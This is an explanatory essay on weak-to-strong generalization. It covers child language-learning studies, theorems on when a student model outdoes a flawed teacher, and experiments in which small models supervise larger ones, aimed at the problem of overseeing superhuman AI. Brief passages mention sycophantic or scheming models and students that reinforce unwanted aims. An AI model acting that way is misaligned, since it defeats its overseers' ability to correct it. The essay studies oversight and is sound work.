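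A learner doesn't need special knowledge of grammar to surpass an imperfect source. Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014) fitted a learning algorithm to Simon's data in *When learners surpass their models*, a mathematical paper named after the original study. Their simulated learner had no built-in expectations about what patterns a language contains, but it could surpass an imperfect source because it used the most common form more often than the source did. Mathematical work on AI models makes a similar distinction between random and systematic error.

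### When learners tidy up and when they copy

Hudson Kam and Newport tested this in the laboratory with small invented languages, whose nouns were followed by short meaningless words that worked roughly like "the" in English. They controlled how often each of these words appeared and whether its use followed a rule. In their 2005 experiments, adults who heard such a word after 45, 60 or 75 percent of nouns mostly learned the inconsistency too, using the word at about the same rate.

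Children were much more likely to impose a rule, though often a strange one. In the 2009 study, 22 children aged about five to seven heard a language in which the main word followed 60 percent of nouns and either nothing or various other words followed the rest. By the end:

- eight used the main word nearly every time
- eight dropped these words altogether
- one always used one of the rarer words
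- two made up another rule, such as using the word only after the object of a sentence
- three had no consistent pattern

Of 12 adults who heard the same kinds of language, only two followed a rule, and both dropped the word. The children's speech was more regular than what they had heard, but fewer than half of them chose the form the experimenters had made most common. Dropping the word made some sense, because the vocabulary lessons had presented every noun without it. In the 2005 version of the experiment, 60 percent of nouns came with the word, or 35 percent if those lessons are counted.

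Austin and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison between random and rule-bound variation. They taught one of two languages to each of 28 children, aged five and six, and 17 adults. In both languages, one short word followed 67 percent of nouns and another followed 33 percent. In the inconsistent language, nothing predicted which of the two words would follow a noun. In the consistent language, four of the six nouns always took the more common word and the other two always took the rarer one.

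With the inconsistent language, adults used the common word 67 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as they had heard it, while children used it 86 percent of the time. With the consistent language, children used the common word 67 percent of the time, and by the last day they used the rarer word with the two exceptional nouns about 81 percent of the time. Although the rarer word was equally rare in both languages, children learned it when it followed a rule and largely abandoned it when it appeared at random.

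If the rarer word had been a teacher's mistake, pupils would mostly have avoided it when the teacher made it at random. They would have learned it if the mistake was systematic, with the teacher making it every time with the same two nouns, even though it was in the minority overall. However, an invented language has no correct version apart from what the experimenters decide, so no child in these studies could have recognised a mistake, as a physics student with outside checks might.

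The tendency to tidy the language also fades early in childhood. In a second experiment, with a 60–40 split, children of seven and eight used the more common word 60 percent of the time, as often as they had heard it, while younger children used it 73 percent of the time. In a third, the most common word followed 40 percent of nouns, another followed 20 percent, and ten rare words shared the rest. The younger children used the most common word 81 percent of the time, the older ones 49 percent and the adults 45 percent. Each group in this experiment had eight to eleven people, so the exact ages and percentages deserve little weight, but the difference between young children and adults is large and appears in several studies.

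Adults also regularize inconsistent language under some conditions. When Hudson Kam and Newport mixed 16 rare words in with one main word, adults used the main word almost 90 percent of the time. One explanation they consider is that learners regularize what they cannot fully remember, and that children reach that point sooner. If so, a learner with a better memory would be more likely to reproduce its teacher's errors, which is a problem for an analogy that relies on the student's greater ability to correct them. But the explanation is unproven. In the second experiment by Austin and colleagues, younger children rated the less common word almost as acceptable as the common one, so they had evidently not forgotten it.

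### The students people remember

Lists of great students and their teachers cannot show how often good guidance produces someone better than the guide, because they leave out nearly all the students who gave up or learned their teachers' mistakes. People tell the story of Leonardo da Vinci's training in Andrea del Verrocchio's workshop because of what Leonardo became. Lorenzo di Credi trained there too and is much less famous. Large databases such as the Mathematics Genealogy Project reduce this problem but do not remove it. The project records people who graduated, so it omits students whose careers ended before the doctorate because of a supervisor's bad advice.

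Even with complete records, students could count as having surpassed a teacher who taught them nothing. If a teacher is weak by the standards of the field, many students will do better simply because most people in the field do. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the deaf children, because they got their language from their parents. They are the strongest evidence here that a learner can outdo a flawed teacher by learning from that teacher. Their case also shows that this works only if the teacher's errors don't form a pattern of their own.

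Simon, at seven, overtook his parents in one skill, not in general ability. He was at an age when people are especially good at acquiring that skill, and the language he was learning had been shaped by human minds like his own. In the other studies, too, the teachers and students were all human. A coach who never reached the NBA still knows what it is like to be tired or to lose confidence before a shot. The studies measured careers, test scores, games won and grammar, and none measured whether students kept the aims their teachers hoped for.

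The studies therefore support BlueDot Impact's modest claim that a less capable party can guide a more capable one, at least in skills and across gaps of ordinary human size. In schools and basketball, less able teachers got worse results on average. These data don't show whether guidance would keep getting gradually worse as the gap widened, or would stop working well short of a superintelligent AI.

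## Mathematical results on when a student can outdo its teacher

Two equally accurate teachers can produce very different students. Suppose Ann and Ben each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 100 from each of ten types. All questions of the same type have the same correct answer. Both teachers get 70 percent right. Ann gets 30 random questions wrong in each type. Ben gets every question wrong in three types and makes no other mistakes.

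Suppose each teacher has a student who sees only the teacher's answers and, for each type of question, learns whichever answer the teacher gave more often. Ann's student sees the correct answer 70 times out of 100 in every type, so scores 100 percent. Ben's student learns the wrong answer for three types and scores 70 percent. A student who memorised the teacher's answer to each question would score 70 percent with either teacher.

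| Teacher | Student learns one answer per type | Student memorises every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (scattered mistakes) | 100% | 70% |
| Ben (three types always wrong) | 70% | 70% |

Ann's student outdoes her for the same reason that Simon signed better than his parents. But Ann's mistakes do not have to be random. Suppose she numbers the questions in each type from 1 to 100 and is wrong whenever the number ends in 3, 6 or 9. A student who considers only the type of question cannot learn this pattern, so she still scores 100 percent. A more observant student, who also considers the numbers, could learn it and score only 70 percent. So whether a mistake is systematic depends partly on the student, and extra ability can make it easier to copy the teacher's mistakes.

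Since 2023, theorists have worked out versions of this example for simplified AI models. Most call the weak supervisor the "teacher", as this section does.

### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

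All three quantities are average squared differences. The errors compare the student's or teacher's answers with the correct ones, and the disagreement compares the trained student's answers with the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15. If the student matches the teacher exactly, the disagreement is 0 and the theorem guarantees only that the student is no worse.

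Suppose "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, and the student can give any number for each type of question. Where the correct answer is "yes", Ann says "yes" 70 times out of 100, so the number that best fits her answers is 0.7. Her error is 0.30 and her disagreement with the student is 0.21. The student's error is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, which is exactly Ann's error minus the disagreement, as the formula predicts. Rounding 0.7 to the nearest answer gives "yes", so the student gets every question right. Ben's student can match him perfectly, so their disagreement is 0 and the student has the same error as Ben, 0.30.

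The proof represents each possible way of answering all the questions as a point in space and measures difference by squared distance. The student can reach only some of these points, and training takes it to the reachable point nearest to the teacher. If the correct answers are also reachable, and the reachable region has no dents or holes, then the lines from the student to the teacher and to the correct answers meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the teacher to the correct answers is at least the squared distance from the teacher to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the correct answers.

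The argument needs four conditions:

- **Squared error.** Pythagoras's theorem concerns squared distances, so another measure of error needs its own proof.
- **Convexity.** Any weighted average of two things the student could learn must itself be something it could learn. This holds when developers train only the last, linear layer of a model and leave the rest alone. In general it fails when they retrain the whole model.
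- **Realizability.** The correct answers must be among the things the student could learn.
- **An exact match to the data.** Training must find the reachable point closest to the teacher over all possible questions, not just over a sample of them.

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version that relaxes the last two conditions but adds error terms. One grows with the square root of the error that remains even in the student's best option. The others shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. These terms can matter in practice. When the researchers trained models to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, using eight teachers of different sizes, the student's average error always exceeded the teacher's error minus the disagreement, by 0.04 to 0.17. The formula still identified the best student, since the student with the smallest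 value of that difference also had the lowest error.

The theorem could be useful to people supervising a superintelligent AI because they can measure disagreement, unlike PGR, without knowing the correct answers. But they would have to assume realizability. If the student's representation of the task is worse than the teacher's, disagreement suggests that the student is less accurate than the teacher. Charikar and colleagues showed this by having the better model teach the worse one. The disagreement then matched the student's loss of accuracy.

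Squared error suits predictions of quantities such as solubility, but developers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, which penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the label. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the theorem to the Bregman divergences, a large family of error measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it underlies cross-entropy.

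KL divergence depends on the direction of comparison. It is 0.51 from a probability of 50 percent to one of 90 percent, and 0.37 from 90 to 50. The extended theorem requires training with the divergence in the opposite direction from the usual one, so it doesn't directly cover ordinary classifier training. It also still requires convexity. For students that lack it, Mulgund and Pabbaraju average the outputs of many models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows. In their experiments, about 100 models were enough for the student's gain to follow its disagreement with the teacher closely.

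Disagreement also limits how far a student can outdo its teacher. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for classification that a student's error can be lower than its teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training on the teacher's labels is meant to minimize this disagreement, so the more closely the student matches its teacher, the smaller its possible advantage.

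### Why a teacher's accuracy does not settle its value

Ann and Ben are equally accurate, but Ann is the better teacher for a student who learns one answer per type. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved a general version of this for linear students under squared error. The student inherits the part of a teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The situations differ only in whether the largest component of the teachers' error lies outside what the student can represent.

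Without any correct answers, people may be unable to find out which situation they are in. Li and Cai describe two possible worlds in which the teacher gives the same answers, the student learns the same thing, and the disagreement between them is 1. Only the correct answers differ:

| | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| World 2 | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training on this teacher's answers makes the student worse in World 1 and better in World 2, and a supervisor without correct answers could not tell which world is real, however much other data they collected. The disagreement theorem depends heavily on realizability, the assumption that the student can fully represent the correct answers. Neither world meets that assumption, so this example does not contradict the theorem.

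A limited number of verified answers can be enough to choose between teachers. Li and Cai found that the number needed depends on how much about the choice remains unresolved, not on the size of the student. So people supervising a superintelligent AI might gain a lot from a few questions whose answers they could establish some other way, if those questions resembled the ones they could not judge.

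### What can keep a student from copying mistakes

In the simplest case, copying a teacher's mistake would make the student get similar questions wrong too. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) treats examples as neighbours if they are alike in some relevant way, such as being paraphrases. If wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, and the student usually gives neighbours the same answer, then copying a mistake would force the student to contradict the teacher on those neighbours. The student therefore matches the teacher best by correcting some of the teacher's mistakes.

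For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, and under some further technical conditions, their bound is:

student's error ≤ mismatch with teacher's labels + teacher's error × (1 − 1.5c)

Here c measures how well the correctly labelled examples connect to the wrongly labelled ones. If c is 1, any large group containing half of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among at least half of the wrongly labelled ones. A larger c lowers the bound.

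Lang and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews with a very crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained language model. On negative reviews, the measured value of c was about 0.85, and the student cut the teacher's error rate from 11 percent to 4 percent. On positive reviews, c was about 0.50, and the student's error rate was up to 35 percent, slightly worse than the teacher's 33 percent. On reviews the teacher had left unlabelled, the student's error rate was 16 percent for negative reviews and 29 percent for positive ones.

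A student that only counts words would have learned nothing beyond the rule, because it could match every label by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight and every other word no weight. The teacher's mistakes were not random, since the rule gives the same review the same label every time. The better student corrected some of them because it could not fit the rule exactly using its pretrained representation of the reviews.

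A student can also improve on its teacher through regularization, a penalty that discourages a model from following its training data too closely. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) studied teachers and students that fit linear formulas, each with its own penalty. For a teacher learning from noisy data, the best penalty is the variance of the noise multiplied by the number of input variables per training example. With a variance of 1, 500 variables and 1,000 examples, the best penalty is 0.5. A teacher with a lower penalty fits some of the noise, and a student with a suitable penalty can often undo part of the damage. If the teacher's penalty in this example is 0.5 or more, no student of this kind can do better.

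Moniri and Hassani also found that a student could outdo a teacher with an optimally tuned penalty if the student used a kind of penalty better suited to the task, for example one that discouraged reliance on less useful variables. They suggest that good pretraining may have that effect. This result is closer to the hope behind elicitation because the student contributes something the teacher lacks, whereas the student of a badly tuned teacher only repairs a fault the teacher could have avoided.

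Limiting the number of labels can have a similar effect to a penalty. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave teacher and student the same capacity and training rule, used no penalty and trained both until they stopped changing. If each model has 1,000 adjustable numbers, a student with 300 of the teacher's labels can match the teacher only in part, while one with 1,000 recovers it completely, including its noise. A student with too few labels learns too little about the task and one with too many inherits too much of the noise, but there can be a range in between where the student does better than the teacher. Depending on the data and the noise, this range may cover almost every number of labels up to 1,000, or there may be two separate ranges.

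When the student had more capacity than the teacher, extra labels helped if capacity was scarcer than labels, but if labels were scarcer, too many of them still eliminated the student's gain. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a large 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues of language models trained on other models' outputs. In that study, the student's advantage over a weaker teacher eventually disappeared as the number of labels grew.

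A student can outdo its teacher without being abler, which is awkward for the teaching analogy. In the analogy, the student's greater ability makes up for the teacher's mistakes. Here, the student improves on the teacher because it sees only a limited number of the teacher's answers, so a student's success does not by itself show that its ability was responsible.

### What pretraining contributes

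Burns and colleagues thought weak labels could work because a pretrained model already knows much of what it needs. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this idea using a mathematical model in which the correct answer depends on a single direction in a high-dimensional space. A student that starts in a random direction is almost certainly at nearly a right angle to the correct one. On the hard tasks they considered, such a student makes essentially no progress even when it trains on the correct answers, at least when the number of examples is proportional to the number of dimensions.

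Pretraining starts the student closer to the correct direction. Within a certain angle of that direction, the useful signal outweighs the teacher's errors, and the student can overtake its teacher. Its progress then stalls at a level set by the teacher's consistent bias. The proof guarantees this only for students that start within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the type of network, but in simulations students overtook their teachers from as far away as 50 degrees. In tests on hundreds of partly trained versions of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo, students early in pretraining failed to outdo their teachers, and the ability appeared fairly suddenly as pretraining went on.

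In some mathematical models, a student can outdo its teacher without pretraining. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed this for simple networks with a random first layer, where the student differs from its teacher only in being wider. Yao, Wang and colleagues accept that such results show what is possible under particular assumptions, and say their own claim about the importance of pretraining applies only to large language models.

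Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that weak labels can elicit something a student only partly knows. Their student has learned roughly where to look for the feature that matters to a task, but not the feature itself. A teacher that specialises in the task can train the student to find that feature while leaving its other abilities mostly intact. The number of training steps depends on the size of the region the student has to search, not on the much larger number of input dimensions. However, the teacher's own error limits the accuracy they guarantee on the task, so the result is better evidence that elicitation works than that the student outperforms its teacher.

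### What happens with unlimited labels

Suppose a student has enough capacity to reproduce its teacher's answer to any question, and it trains only to match the teacher, on unlimited labels, until no mismatch remains. The student will then copy the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. Every mechanism that lets a student do better breaks one of these assumptions, for instance by restricting what the student can represent or ending its training early.

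Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, tracked a student's error throughout training, in networks like those of Medvedev and colleagues. On their scale, the error starts at 1, the same as that of a model that always outputs zero. It falls at first because the student learns the broad patterns in the teacher's answers before the fine detail that contains much of the teacher's error. Later the student learns that detail too, and its error rises until it equals the teacher's.

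Stopping the student's training at the right moment can greatly reduce its error. In the paper's formulas, the student's error can never be lower than the square of the teacher's, and in favourable cases it comes within a constant factor of that limit. If the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's might be around 0.01. If the teacher's error is 0.9, the student's is at least 0.81, so a very poor teacher cannot produce a good student. The right moment depends on how complex the correct answers are, which people supervising a superintelligent AI may not know. Some tasks also combine simple and complex parts that need different stopping times.

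In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) studied classification with a teacher whose labels are close to random guesses. Depending on the conditions, the student either learned the task or ended up guessing too. How the student's error relates to the teacher's therefore depends on the type of task and on how well the student's representation of the data suits it.

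The 2025 forum post that compared weak supervision to a textbook full of typos examines the same limit using Bayesian reasoning. In this approach, a learner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts belief towards those that predict the data best. A strong student considers more hypotheses than its weak teacher, but these do not necessarily include "answer as the teacher does", so the student may not settle on that hypothesis even with many labels.

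The post uses a coin example to show that the conclusion does not follow. The teacher believes the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and thinks the two equally likely. Drawing each label separately from these beliefs produces an irregular mixture of heads and tails. A student with the same two hypotheses and many others may still lack the fair-coin hypothesis, which is the one that fits the labels. So the student may have to be much stronger than the teacher before it is sure to imitate the teacher. Similarly, a computer needs far more power than an old video game console had to reproduce the console faithfully. A commenter objected that this teacher would only ever produce all heads or all tails, so it is unfair to expect the student to learn a mixture. The post acknowledges that drawing labels one by one is a drastic simplification.

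This reasoning suggests that as a student's ability grows, it at first becomes less likely to copy its teacher's mistakes, then more likely. The post argues that as the gap widens, the student must eventually become able to represent the teacher's whole way of answering, given enough labels. This may happen sooner if the student's pretraining data includes a lot of the teacher's output, as it does when people supervise an AI trained on enormous amounts of human writing.

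The post also says that elicitation is unlikely to exceed the best performance in the pretraining data, which in many fields is top human performance. It says the design of neural networks may take models somewhat further, since they do answer questions nobody has asked before.

As a remedy, the post proposes treating the teacher's labels as weak evidence. An ordinary Bayesian update treats an observation as certain, whereas a softer update might only double the odds, from 2:1 to 4:1, which raises a probability from two thirds to four fifths. But if the hypothesis "copy the teacher, mistakes and all" starts at odds of 1:1,000 and each mistaken label doubles them, ten such labels bring it to slightly better than even. The post therefore also limits the labels' total influence by making each one count for less than the one before. If the factors were 2, then the square root of 2, then the fourth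 root, and so on, their product would never exceed 4, so the odds on copying could never pass 4:1,000.

The same limit restricts what the student can learn from correct labels, and someone has to decide in advance how much weight to give the teacher's evidence. The post describes its formal details as rushed, and does not claim that the proposal improves the prospects for superhuman performance or for answering unfamiliar kinds of question.

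### Which assumptions could hold for human teachers

Some of the assumptions are plausible for people. Many human mistakes are slips like Ann's, made through tiredness or haste by people who answer similar questions correctly. Others are misconceptions like Ben's, and if most supervisors share one, collecting more of their answers doesn't help. Nobody knows how common each kind would be on tasks too hard for people to judge, or whether people would be right often enough for their most common answer to be correct.

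Realizability is a safe assumption for a pupil learning algebra, because millions of others have learned it. It may also be reasonable to assume that a superintelligent AI could represent the correct answer to a physics question. The assumption is harder to assess for questions about what people want, partly because people disagree about the correct answers.

The assumption that the student cannot represent its teacher's mistakes probably suits human pupils better than a superintelligent AI. Pupils cannot fully model a teacher's mind, and most forget much of what the teacher said, but a superintelligent AI might be able to predict its supervisors' answers in detail. A model that can represent its supervisors' mistakes won't necessarily learn them, and developers control how many labels it sees and how long it trains. This gives them more control than a schoolteacher has, though the best settings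 depend on facts about the task and the errors that developers may not be able to measure.

These proofs rely on simplifications such as linear learners, random features or normally distributed data. None fully describes a large language model, let alone a person, so the thresholds they give would not carry over to people supervising an AI. The students in these proofs only reduce a measured error, so the proofs also do not cover sycophants or schemers of the kind Cotra describes.

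## Experiments in which small AI models teach larger ones

Only experiments can show how far real language models behave as the proofs predict. Most copy a design that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which small models supervise large ones. Burns and colleagues tested it on three kinds of task, using base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest model took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

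### Language, chess and human preferences

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a piece of writing. Burns and colleagues turned them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. In the chess task, a model saw the moves leading up to a position and had to find the best next move. In the third task, it had to predict which of two answers from an AI assistant a person had preferred. Reward models make the same kind of prediction in RLHF, so this task is the closest of the three to how developers use human judgment now.

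| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even across very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 across some narrow gaps | PGR falls |
| Human preferences | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR changes little |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but they recovered the smallest share of the performance gap when predicting human preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that basic RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models. They left open why preferences were so much harder than the language tasks, but the student may have needed a better grasp of the material before weak labels could elicit much of its ability. In one experiment, its PGR rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 when they first fine-tuned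 it on the text of the conversations, without revealing which answers people preferred.

Weak labels can also improve a student in ways that its answers don't reveal. Burns and colleagues used correct answers to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. On a subset of the language tasks, the probe scored 72 percent when reading a base model and 78 percent when reading a student trained on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct answers gave 82 percent. Training on a flawed supervisor's labels had therefore made the correct distinction easier to find inside the student, although the probe needed correct answers to find it.

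### Trusting the student and teaching in stages

Burns and colleagues tried to stop students from learning their supervisors' mistakes by adding a confidence loss to the training, which trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 40 percent and the student gives it 80 percent. The method rounds the student's answer up to 100 percent and, for the largest students, gives it three quarters of the weight. The target becomes 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 100, or 85 percent, so the student trains towards "yes" although the supervisor rated "no" more likely. The weight on the student's own answers starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, so that the student can first learn what the task is from the supervisor's labels.

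On the language tasks, this method raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. It helped little, or did harm, on some datasets where larger models did worse even when trained on correct answers. The method requires a rough estimate of how many answers should be "yes" to set the cut-off for rounding, and Burns and colleagues considered this practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

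The confidence loss strengthens whatever the student already leans towards. This is useful when the student's answer is right and the supervisor's is wrong, but it could also strengthen the student's misconceptions or unwanted aims.

Another method, bootstrapping, replaces one large gap in size between supervisor and student with several smaller ones. A small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then labels new examples for a still larger one. On chess, Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student. Accuracy kept rising with the student's size, whereas it had levelled off with direct supervision. But bootstrapping brought only small improvements on language tasks and none in predicting human preferences.

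### Whether a wider gap means less recovery

On language tasks, PGR fell with a weaker supervisor but rose with a stronger student. Both changes widen the gap in ability, so these results don't support a simple version of the claim, made by critics of the teaching analogy, that guidance will fail when the gap is wide enough. The effect of a stronger student is the more relevant one, because human supervisors will change little while AI models improve.

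The chess results support the critics. As the student models got larger, their accuracy levelled off, while the accuracy of the same models trained on correct answers kept rising. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same base model without any fine-tuning.

Later results suggest that the chess pattern depends on the models. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports chess experiments with two families of openly available models, Qwen3 and OLMo2. Its accuracy figures imply that when the smallest Qwen3 model was the supervisor, plain training gave a PGR of about 0.94 for a student with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and about the same for one with 14 billion. With OLMo2, PGR fell from 0.67 for a student the same size as its supervisor to 0.38 for one 13 times larger.

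Nobody knows where a superintelligent AI would fall on these scales. Burns and colleagues hoped people would not have to supervise one directly. They planned to align a moderately superhuman model first and have it do the research needed to align its successors. They suggested this might, for example, require bridging a gap of at most 10,000 times in effective computation, well within the range they tested. The plan still depends on people supervising the first such model successfully, and on having enough time before much stronger ones arrive.

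### What the students had already seen

Students may have done well partly because of pretraining leakage, meaning that they had already seen human-level answers to similar questions. The GPT-4 family's pretraining data very probably included science questions much like those in the tests. The largest models did about as well on many of the language tasks after seeing five solved examples as after full fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues warned that leakage could make their results too optimistic.

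PGR can be high even when much of a student's success has nothing to do with its supervisor. In one experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the supervisor answered 52.6 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly, the untrained student 79.4 percent, and the same student after training on correct answers 87.0 percent. The student would have had a PGR of 0.78 before any training. Plain training on the supervisor's labels then raised its score to 86.0 percent. That gain is better evidence for the teaching analogy than the PGR alone, because the student improved with help from a supervisor that scored almost 27 points lower. Some of the gain, however, may have come from practice with the format of the questions.

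To avoid pretraining leakage, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervise a much better model that had been pretrained on unlabeled images alone. The task was to identify what a photograph showed.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, the supervisor | 56.6% |
| Student trained on AlexNet's labels | 64.2% |
| Same model trained on correct labels | 74.9% |

The PGR was (64.2 − 56.6) ÷ (74.9 − 56.6), or 0.415. A second, less capable student reached 60.7 percent under a ceiling of 63.7, for a PGR of 0.58. Weak labels can therefore elicit an ability that a model has never seen anyone demonstrate. But the categories were ordinary ones, like those people use for animals and objects, and pictures of the same kind of thing tend to look alike. A superintelligent AI might rely on distinctions for which people have no categories, in which case a supervisor could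 not label examples by those distinctions, even inaccurately.

### Replications with other models

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the language experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student from a different developer. It used 25 datasets, including those of Burns and colleagues. On four datasets every model was almost perfect, which left no gap to recover. The student did better than its supervisor on the other 21.

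The improvements were harder to reproduce. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was small and could easily have been chance. This is consistent with the original result, because Burns and colleagues also found little benefit at this size. EleutherAI also had the student relabel its own training data and then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, which brought no consistent gain. EleutherAI noted that repeating this many times might lead a student to whatever pattern was most natural to it, whether or not that pattern had anything to do with the task.

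Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, investigated why some tasks yield larger gains than others. They trained 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks and measured how much the supervisor's and student's mistakes overlapped, beyond the overlap that their accuracies alone would produce. Students gained more when the overlap was smaller, with a correlation of −0.85 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Much of this reflected differences in accuracy, and the correlation shrank to −0.35 after controlling for them.

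The "weak" supervisors were usually better at the task than their "strong" students when the teaching began. The supervisors had already trained on correct answers and scored 79.2 percent on average, while the students started at 75.1 percent and finished at 82.5, under a ceiling of 86.3. The students were "strong" only in their potential. People supervising a superintelligent AI would probably not start with that advantage over it.

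The supervisors seem to have taught the students some new things as well as drawing out what they already knew. On questions that the supervisor got right and the model trained on correct answers got wrong, the student was right 42.2 percent of the time. This could be encouraging for human supervisors, who may know things that an AI doesn't. It is less encouraging for long chains of AI supervisors, because Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 language models, the mistakes of the more capable ones were more alike.

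### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In most of these experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of question it was trained on. People supervising a superhuman model would often face questions unlike any they had studied. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had AlexNet, trained only on clean photographs, label photographs distorted in 19 ways. For 11 of the distortions, the stronger model trained on those labels did worse than AlexNet.

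More natural changes gave much the same result. Supervisors trained on wildlife photographs from one set of cameras labelled pictures from other cameras, those trained on medical images from some hospitals labelled images from another, and those trained on satellite images from one period labelled images from a different one. Plain training gave an average PGR of only 0.018 across the three tests. The confidence loss raised it to 0.028 and bootstrapping to 0.067. PGR was higher on text, ranging from about 0.11 to 0.5 when supervisors labelled product reviews by unfamiliar customers, or American medical exam questions after training on Indian ones.

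As a remedy, Jeon and colleagues gave each student several supervisors. The student trained first on examples where all of them agreed, then gradually learned how much weight to give each one. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it was never told which answers were correct. With three supervisors, the average PGR on the image tasks rose to 0.16. A panel of human experts could serve as the supervisors, but if they all shared a misconception, the student would learn it at the start of training.

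People might instead label only the easy questions, which they can answer correctly. Burns and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average, and often on puzzles somewhat harder than those in their training data. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Choosing which labels to use

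Developers could try to discard a supervisor's wrong labels before training the student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity, whether each of its answers was right, and kept only the answers the network rated most reliable. On general-knowledge questions, students trained on these filtered labels did about as well as students trained on correct answers in five of eight pairings, and significantly better in one.

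On chess puzzles, the researchers combined the filter with bootstrapping, starting from a supervisor that solved 6.9 percent. The last student in the chain solved 48.2 percent, while the same model trained on an equal number of correct solutions, the supposed ceiling, solved 40.0 percent. Most of the advantage came from the filter's choice of puzzles. When the researchers kept that selection but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, a student trained without bootstrapping scored 43.6 percent, almost the same as the 44.1 percent it reached with the supervisor's moves.

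The filter has to be trained on questions with known answers. These can come from a different set than the questions it is later used on, but the filter became less reliable when the researchers moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also depends on reading the supervisor's internal activity, which developers can do with a small AI model but not with a person. A version for human supervisors would need some other sign of when a person is likely to be right.

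A small model can also pass on a change in its behaviour instead of labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), researchers improved a small model by reinforcement learning and compared the probability it assigned to each piece of text before and after. They then had the large model write its own answers and trained it towards text whose probability had risen in the small model. For the same number of reinforcement-learning steps, this worked better than training the large model directly. The method saves computation, but the small model still needed a reward to learn from, so the result does not show who could judge the hardest work.

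### A score of 0.97 from AI researchers

In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, students recovered the least of the performance gap on human preferences. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is the full account of Anthropic's April 2026 study and reports that AI research agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a task of this kind. The supervisor and student were both small models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then spent five days inventing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings, at a cost of about $18,000.

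One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, is close to pure elicitation. It searches the student's internal activity for a direction that separates better answers from worse ones, using the fact that a verdict should reverse when the two answers swap places. This search needs no labels, but it doesn't show which end of the direction means "better". A majority vote of the supervisor's labels settles that, so for this step the labels only have to be right more often than not. The labels also help to choose which examples the student trains on. Later training rewards the student for verdicts that are confident and stay consistent when the answers swap places.

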